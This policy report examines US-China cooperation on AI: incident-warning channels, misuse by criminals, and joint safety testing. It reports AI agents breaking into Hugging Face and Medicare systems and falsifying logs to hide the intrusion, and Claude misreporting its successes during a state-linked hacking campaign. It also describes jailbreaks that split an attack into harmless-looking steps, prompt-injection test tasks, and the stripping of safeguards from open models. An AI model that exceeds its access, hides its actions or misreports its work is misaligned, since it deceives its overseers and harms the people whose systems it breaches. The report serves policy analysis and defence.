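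A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

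Open-weight models make reporting even harder, because their developers cannot see what others do with the copies. China's government therefore could not warn of many incidents involving Chinese models, even if it wanted to. Bessent has complained that attackers use such models, and a channel based on developers' reports would do little about that.

Triolo suggests that the two governments alert each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, and officials would be more likely to take each one seriously. But an intruder may spend weeks inside a network before doing any damage, and a warning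 is most useful during that time. Triolo's threshold would catch the intrusion early, but it would also produce many alerts about trivial break-ins.

Technical staff could exchange routine notices of any unauthorised access by an AI agent, and reserve urgent alerts for incidents affecting hospitals, power grids and similar systems. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

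Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two governments could readily agree to report accidents, but neither is likely to report its own espionage. Each might suspect the other of calling an attack an accident, though the recipient of a report would have some means of checking it. For example, if Washington said it had shut down the agents, Chinese defenders could see whether the intrusions stopped.

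The channel needs staff who can receive an alert at any hour and understand it. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but its officials are not the obvious people to analyse an intrusion. Triolo proposes placing dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. On the American side, CAISI has the expertise, but it also publishes its tests of Chinese models, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it about their failures. They might prefer a separate office with a narrow task. EconoTimes noted that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel.

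Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning would include the time of the incident, the systems affected, what the agent did and whether it is still running. It need not include the model's weights or how the developer trained it. Explaining how the agent got in is harder, because if it used a flaw that no one has repaired, a full description would give the other government a means of attack. The sender could instead share the internet addresses and file names the agent used, so that defenders can search for traces of it without learning the flaw.

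Companies would want protection too, because a report could expose them to lawsuits or embarrass them in front of customers. Requiring governments to keep the notices confidential would encourage reporting, but it would also keep victims in other countries from learning about the incidents unless the rule made an exception for them.

The sender of a warning needs to know that it has arrived and that the recipient does not regard it as a trick. A minimal duty to answer would require the recipient to acknowledge the message within an hour or so and later report what the defenders found. Neither September text includes such a duty. The history of earlier hotlines suggests that it may be the hardest part to secure between these two governments.

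### An earlier hotline that failed

Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That line, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, was a teletype link that carried written messages. Their agreement required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would have much the same use, since its main message would often be that an alarming event is not an attack.

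The United States and China agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and Wei Fenghe, his Chinese counterpart. The equipment worked, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

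American officials tend to regard such lines as most valuable when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated military contact as dependent on good relations, and have suspended it to show displeasure. Some also suspect that a reliable line would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. If Chinese officials see the AI channel the same way, they could ignore an alert during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, when each side would be quickest to suspect an attack.

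The AI channel could avoid part of this problem. A call between defence ministers is politically significant, and so is refusing one. A technical notice to an office that handles dozens a year would matter less politically, and staff could acknowledge it without asking a minister. Triolo expects that an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension. For that to happen, the two governments would first have to use it for minor incidents, so that answering becomes routine.

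### The Australian Medicare case

An incident in Australia that came to light shortly before the September summit tests this design. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. VOA cites this breach and the one at Hugging Face as examples of incidents that a channel would have to handle.

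The first step failed in two ways. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice what its agent had done, and then between ten and forty days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it made the discovery. The second delay is easier to prevent, because a law can set a deadline that runs from discovery. To shorten the first, developers would have to monitor running agents more closely and keep records that the agents cannot alter.

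A channel between governments would not have made up for either delay. Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the channel had already been open. Washington could not have sent a warning in June or July, because OpenAI itself did not know of the intrusion. Chinese investigators might have found it first and traced it to an American company. They would then have had to decide, without any explanation, whether it was an accident or an American operation, which is the decision the channel should make easier.

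The agreement would not have helped Australia either. It covers warnings between the United States and China, and neither summary mentions any duty to inform a third country. If OpenAI had told the US government in August, American officials might well have called Australia, their close ally, but nothing in the September agreement would have required them to. A following state with weaker ties to the United States would have less reason to expect a warning.

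Such a state could require foreign AI companies to report directly to it as a condition of doing business there. Australia is probably a large enough market to make this work, but companies might ignore a small country's rule or withdraw. The alternative is a wider agreement, like the one on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that a nuclear accident on its territory may affect.

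A system for warning other countries about AI incidents would have to rely on companies much more than one for nuclear accidents. Any country with the right instruments can detect fallout, and the wind gives some idea of which countries it will reach next. An AI agent can enter computers in several countries within minutes, and often only the developer's logs will show where it went. The developer would therefore have to identify every affected country before any government could warn them all.

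## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and criminals

American and Chinese officials repeatedly raised misuse by nonstate actors in their 2026 contacts on AI. In May, Bessent said that addressing such misuse was a purpose of the talks and that Washington could seek an agreement because American companies were winning the race, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In September, he said the next step would be shared protocols for such threats, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. In November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials still planned talks on managing misuse. Neither government had published a protocol by early December.

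### Why rivals agree on this danger

A government with its own army and cyber forces gains nothing when a private group acquires similar capabilities. It can't easily deter people who have no territory to lose, and a pathogen won't stay in the country where someone releases it. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs essay, gives the example of an individual who uses AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, which is equally dangerous whether that person lives in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi".

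Neither government can remove the danger by regulating only its own companies, because attackers can choose which model to use. If nine developers block their models from helping with an attack and a tenth does not, the attacker will use the tenth developer's model. Protection everywhere therefore depends on the least protected model that is capable enough to help with the attack. Strict safeguards on the best models only delay attackers until a similar model with fewer restrictions appears.

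The same reasoning makes developers reluctant to add safeguards first. A company that does so loses some customers, and the public gains little if a competitor leaves them out. An agreement could solve this problem without requiring much trust. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Zhang and Du argue that the United States could cooperate with China on safety without sharing its models or slowing down, since both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

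### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but failed to make an effective biological weapon before it killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The difficulty of acquiring practical skill has protected the public at least as much as secrecy has, so the question about AI is whether it can supply that skill.

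The best evidence comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 153 people from around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups received training only in safety and the basics of using AI. In the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

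The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI users did better on some tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of AI users reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with no effect, but a threefold improvement is unlikely.

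The models did worst at DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching someone else.

The headline result is less reassuring than it seems. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the successful participants had not shown that they could carry out such a project alone. A trained biologist, however, might have gained more from the models by catching their errors. Hong and colleagues caution against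 using their results to estimate the worst case.

The models have also changed since the trial. The newest it included were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in its last weeks. Participants used the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is newer than anything in the trial. GLM-5.2 is free to download, so a novice can now have a stronger general model than the participants had, also without a filter. The trial's main lesson is that a high overall score doesn't guarantee good laboratory advice. But errors in analysing sequences had held participants back, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer of them. There seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models, so nobody can say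 with confidence how much the risk has grown.

### Safeguards on Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has issued at least five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. For an early report, testers used publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar tasks in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek has since replaced those models.

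GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, where no malicious purpose was stated. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so this result is only weak evidence of how useful the model would be to an attacker.

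The comparison also depends partly on how companies deliver their models. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters in place, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, where any online filters from Z.ai and DeepSeek would not apply. The results fairly reflect what a user of each would encounter, but they don't prove that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. They probably understate the risk from the open models in one way, because CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place, and someone with the weights can remove those too.

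Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In the simulated corporate network described earlier, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly protected networks once someone had given it access. Many clinics and town councils have networks like this.

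A major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also reported that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports.

### Criminals who already use AI

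Evidence that criminals use AI is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal used Claude to break in, choose which files to take and write the extortion notes, work that would previously have needed a team.

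In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently motivated by money, who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker had limited skill and got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages. When a target was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. AI mainly increased the number of victims one person could reach, and ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the break-ins.

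Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The disclosure does not show that anyone came close to making a weapon.

Known cases of misuse are a biased sample, because only a company that runs a model itself can search its records for misuse. Claude may be prominent in these cases because Anthropic looks closely and publishes a lot. A lack of similar reports about GLM or Kimi would be poor evidence that criminals avoid them.

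### What each measure asks of whom

Governments have several ways to make misuse harder. They differ greatly in how the burden falls.

| Measure | The United States | China | States without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Require suppliers to screen | The same | The same, where they have suppliers |
| Safeguards and tests before release | Slower launches, mostly of closed models | Delayed or withheld open weights | Later access to free models |
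| Customer checks | Some lost sales | Checks by companies that host models | Foreign companies vet their citizens |
| Protecting weights from theft | Heavy spending by its companies | Less spending, since many weights become public | Security at data centres that host foreign models |
| Sharing threat information | Reveal how its companies detect misuse | Admit when attackers use its models or territory | Report attacks on their networks |

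DNA screening is the easiest measure to agree on. Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence normally has to buy DNA from a specialist company. The company's software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and its staff can check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an international consortium. Hong and colleagues did not include buying materials in their trial, so screening is an additional obstacle that their participants did not face.

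Screening burdens all sides about equally and does not restrict competition in AI. Its weakest link is any supplier that fails to screen, so countries with no AI industry also have a real part to play. Screening software needs regular updates. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could alter dangerous sequences enough for the software to miss many of them, and that an update closed most of the gap.

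Testing matters most for models whose weights a company plans to publish, since it cannot recall them afterwards. A useful test of an open model would also include trying to remove its safeguards, as a determined attacker would. Governments could compare such tests, but they would need to be careful, because learning to test for a dangerous capability can come close to learning how to build it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

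AI companies can screen only the people who use their models through an account. OpenAI or Anthropic can ask for identification before unlocking advanced cyber features and can close accounts that look suspicious, but Moonshot cannot do this for a downloaded copy of Kimi. The largest open models need expensive hardware that most criminals would have to rent, so both governments could require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. Those checks would not cover someone running a small model on a laptop.

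Protecting model weights from theft is mainly in the leading state's interest, because its companies have the most valuable secrets. A thief who copied a closed model could use it without the company's filters or monitoring. China has a similar interest in keeping criminals away from unpublished Chinese models, but the United States worries at least as much about theft by China as about theft by criminals. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced a declaration in which the United States and nine partners, a group that excludes China, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA reported that Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

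If AI companies shared threat information, a company that bans a suspicious user could warn the others before that person tries again elsewhere. Companies can exchange email addresses, payment details and descriptions of an attacker's methods without revealing how their models work. Sharing is harder between governments, because each has to decide whether the other would catch an attacker or warn the attacker.

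### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

Both governments already accept a legal duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from nonstate actors. The UN Security Council unanimously imposed this duty in Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology was exposed. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state, including those that would never have signed a treaty on the subject.

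The resolution imposes three main duties. States must not support nonstate actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid these actors to make, acquire or use such weapons. They must also control the materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports. Each government chooses its own laws and agencies, which makes this coordination in the sense used earlier.

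A committee of the Security Council collects national reports and helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it. Nearly every state has reported at least once, but the committee has no inspectors and cannot punish a state for doing too little. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, so one state may meet its duty with a detailed licensing system and another with a single paragraph in its criminal code. The committee's reviews have found larger gaps in biological controls than in nuclear or chemical ones, partly because pathogens are present in hospitals and in nature and are easy to grow from a small sample. Poorer states often lack the laboratories, customs officers and lawyers that the controls require.

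A government would clearly violate the resolution if it knowingly helped a terrorist group use an AI model to design a biological weapon. The resolution less clearly covers a company that publishes a general-purpose model. The duty to control "related materials" extends to technology, but mainly to items on international or national control lists, and few governments would list a model that millions of people use for everyday tasks such as writing emails. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

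A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make its developers test for biological and cyber misuse before release. China might welcome working through the United Nations, which it wants to lead on AI, but the Trump administration has resisted UN work on the subject. A duty that each state interprets for itself raises the general standard, but protection against misuse depends on the state that does least. An AI resolution would therefore need an agreed minimum test. The Security Council set no equivalent minimum in its 2004 resolution.

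### China's position

China's first detailed official discussion of terrorist misuse of AI is in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The standards committee TC260 published it on 15 September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the 2024 version already mentioned the risk that malicious actors could gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons.

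The 2025 version explained how this could happen, in terms an American official might have used. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic weapons knowledge, and some systems can also look up further documents. Without proper controls, extremists or terrorists could use these systems to learn how to make and use such weapons, according to a passage quoted in People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

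Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260's framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer found its remedies for this unsatisfying, because TC260 asked only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. TC260 was more specific about weapons, advising developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic. It is guidance, but they expect Chinese agencies to turn parts of it into binding standards fairly quickly.

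A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further. It acknowledges that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy, and it sets out what people must not do when downloading and using open-source models. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules, and lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks to the AI supply chain. The framework still isn't law, but regulators can use it to assess companies, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

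China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, the analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A developer that only publishes model weights for others to run may therefore face fewer checks than one that operates a chatbot in Beijing, even though weights are harder to control once released.

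Chinese officials also reject the idea that the danger comes mainly from China. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no single country or company could solve the problem, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

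### Open weights and who would pay for a ban

Even if both governments recognise the risk of open weights, an agreement to withhold the most dangerous ones would be difficult because China would lose the most from it. Free models attract users abroad who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company or pay for a service that trails the American ones. They also help China present itself as a country that shares AI with poorer states. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

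OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best models closed, so a ban on open models would barely affect them and would remove their cheapest competitors. Chinese officials therefore have reason to wonder about the motives of Americans who propose one. An article in Just Security argues that the United States should gather evidence on the risks of Chinese models and also take direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". A reader in Beijing may see the evidence-gathering as a pretext for that action.

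Opinion in the United States is also divided. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, although they conceded that the risks were real. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. CBS News notes that Anthropic did not sign.

The best example of an open model helping defenders came that same month, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the safeguards mistook their work for an attack and blocked it, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. Defenders sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material, but this doesn't mean everyone needs one, because a closed developer could relax its safeguards for verified security teams. However, a hospital in a poor country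 may have trouble getting onto an American company's list of trusted users.

Some Chinese developers have begun to limit the dangerous capabilities they release. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had removed cyber-related material from its training data and did not want to publish weights that advance the frontier of cyber capability, according to a Reuters report carried by the Iranian news agency Mehr. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced offensive cyber skills. DeepSeek has said it may stop publishing the weights of a model that reaches or passes the frontier in a dangerous field, unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety, Actualno reports.

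These steps are welcome but may achieve less than hoped. Skill at attacking software overlaps with skill at writing it, so a good coding model may keep much of the ability, and users can retrain it on the missing data. DeepSeek's rule depends on the company's own analysis and applies only to models at or beyond the frontier, so it would not cover a trailing model that criminals could still use.

China may set mandatory limits on its AI models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think Chinese regulation could change very soon as the models improve. Beijing has its own reasons to act, since criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese banks as easily as against American ones. It would accept a rule of its own more easily than a concession to Washington.

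Biology is a better starting point for an agreement than cyber. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, whereas coding is among the most valuable things these models do. TC260 already advises developers to leave weapons-related data out of training, so an agreement to do this would require Chinese companies to follow their own government's guidance. American companies that publish weights could accept the same rule without losing much business.

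### When the attacker may work for a state

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that two months earlier it had detected a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. It concluded "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. If Anthropic is right, this case contradicts an assumption behind the case for cooperation, that governments and attackers are on opposite sides.

The operators used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small steps that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making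 only four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also reported successes it had not had and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic published little of the technical evidence other investigators would need to trace the group, and some security researchers complained about this. Anthropic also favours tighter controls on China. The claim could still be true, and American agencies have accused China of similar campaigns for years. China's government says it opposes all hacking and regularly dismisses such accusations as unproven.

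If Anthropic is right, GTG-1002 was not a nonstate actor, so a promise to deny AI to nonstate actors would not cover it. Resolution 1540 has the same limit, because it defines a nonstate actor as one not acting under a state's lawful authority. Many hackers are not clearly state or nonstate actors. Some are contractors who spy for a government and also steal for themselves, and some are criminals whom a government tolerates as long as they attack foreigners. A government could sincerely promise to fight cybercrime and still protect these hackers.

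Sharing detailed information about cyber threats is risky when the attackers may work for the government receiving it. If the hacking group GTG-1002 works for the Chinese state, and American officials told their Chinese counterparts how Anthropic had detected it, its next campaign would be harder to find. China would have the same worry about reporting a group with ties to American intelligence. The two governments could still exchange warnings about ransomware gangs that attack hospitals in both countries. They could also share facts that help victims without revealing the method of detection, such as which software flaw needs repair.

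Biological threats raise this problem less often. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and neither can defend a group that tries to make them. Washington has questioned whether China has fully complied, so some suspicion would remain. But a suspicious DNA order or a banned account that asked about pathogens is much less likely than a network intrusion to lead back to an intelligence service. Each government would also have more to lose by ignoring such a warning than by acting on it.

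## Joint testing and shared safety research

Governments have to test what AI models can do before they can warn one another about dangerous ones or agree to restrict them. They also need better methods for keeping AI systems under human control. Allies already work together on both. Rivals could too, but each would worry that joint work might strengthen the other's models or reveal its own secrets.

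### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks that a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance AI capabilities for everyone. It could help the rival more than the state itself. It could expose sensitive information, including some that has little to do with AI, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides use. They then assessed verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations against these risks.

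Verification mechanisms are technical means of confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Confirming such a claim seldom makes a model more capable, and the two sides can limit what each learns by agreeing in advance which claims to check. The exposure of secrets is a greater concern, because engineers who design a check for AI chips may need detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector in a data centre might see how its owners protect it. A rival could also plant a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

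Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, for example for reporting AI incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models to write them. The main danger is that a state pushes for standards that favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have done this in telecommunications, though they consider such behaviour the exception.

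States can also share infrastructure for safety research, meaning hardware and software such as a computing cluster. Much of it would be just as useful for building stronger models, and a partner could misuse the computing power or tamper with the software. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage unnoticed on a shared system. Programs that only run tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are safer to share because they need not reveal anything about national systems.

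Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival can copy their methods, even though testing doesn't directly improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it. In a joint test, a state may have to give its rival access to the model itself.

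Verification and protocols ranked highest because both can start from facts that the two sides already share. But the risks vary as much within each area as between areas. A joint test for biased answers, which is a form of evaluation, is safer than joint work on a chip that reports its own use, which is a form of verification. Governments would do better to judge each project separately than to approve or reject a whole area.

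Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on examples and did not estimate how likely each risk is or how much damage it would do. They also did not compare the projects' benefits, and a fairly risky project that prevents accidents could be worth more than a safe one that has no effect. They do not claim to have listed every risk, and they say their ranking is no reason to avoid infrastructure or evaluations.

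### Reporting a test without exchanging the questions

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each test whether AI models know how to make biological weapons. They could agree on how to report the results and keep their test questions private, or they could exchange the questions.

If they agree only on reporting, each institute tells the other why it ran the test, how it wrote and checked the questions, which version of the model it used, how it scored the answers and how uncertain the score is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the testers repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74 to 89, so a model that scored 87 might be no better. With this information, the institutes could compare their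 conclusions without either learning anything about weapons. However, neither could confirm that the other had written good questions or reported its score honestly.

If two institutes exchange their test questions, each can run the other's test on its own models and see whether the results agree. But the answers may contain instructions for making a weapon, and the choice of questions may show which steps the other government's experts consider hardest. Developers could also train their models on the questions, and a high score would then mean little. Neither institute could undo the exchange if relations broke down.

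Canada advises sharing such question sets only with carefully vetted recipients who need them. Other evaluators can receive a description of how the institute built the set and perhaps some invented examples. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar division for tests of AI and biology. It treats the research question and main findings as suitable for the public, reserves detailed threat scenarios for trusted networks, and limits private datasets to private disclosure. A rival government would probably get little more than the public does.

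Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure systems that run a test while keeping its questions private. If these prove reliable, one institute could test another's model without either institute revealing its secrets. Both institutes would still have to trust the system, so this form of testing depends on progress in verification.

Allies also have to choose what information to share. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with their partner institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The institutes agreed in early 2026 that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share among the questions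 still unresolved.

### What government institutes have tested together

The partners belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten governments and their institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement (2024), the network promised to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions.

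In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a narrower purpose, to build shared ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The new name drops the word "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the American institute's name. A network that only measures AI is probably easier for the United States to stay in, but it has less reason to advise governments on how to respond to a bad result.

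The network has run three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean testers carried out the pilot in 2024 on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The second test, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, and lists every network member except the United States as a participant.

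The United States was also missing from the third test, which the network calls its largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The United States remains a member, and its testers still work directly with Britain's, as they did on Kimi K3. But the United States, which has the most capable models, has left most of the network's joint testing to countries that trail it.

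To test for fraud and leaks, the testers gave two models the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not hurt anyone. The report does not name the models. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46 per cent of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 per cent.

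Not all the failures involved dangerous behavior. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not complete one, and such failures were common. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues present the scores as less important than what the participants learned about testing.

One lesson was that using AI models to mark other models' work saves a great deal of time but is error-prone. One of the two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. When they disagreed, the AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, they classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country whose people speak such a language therefore has good reason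 to send its own testers, even if it has no frontier developer. Kenya joined the third exercise and wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

In the cyberattack tests, faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. A government that relied on the scores alone might have thought the models safer than they were. Knowing about these faults is useful to any tester, and sharing the finding does not reveal a method of attack.

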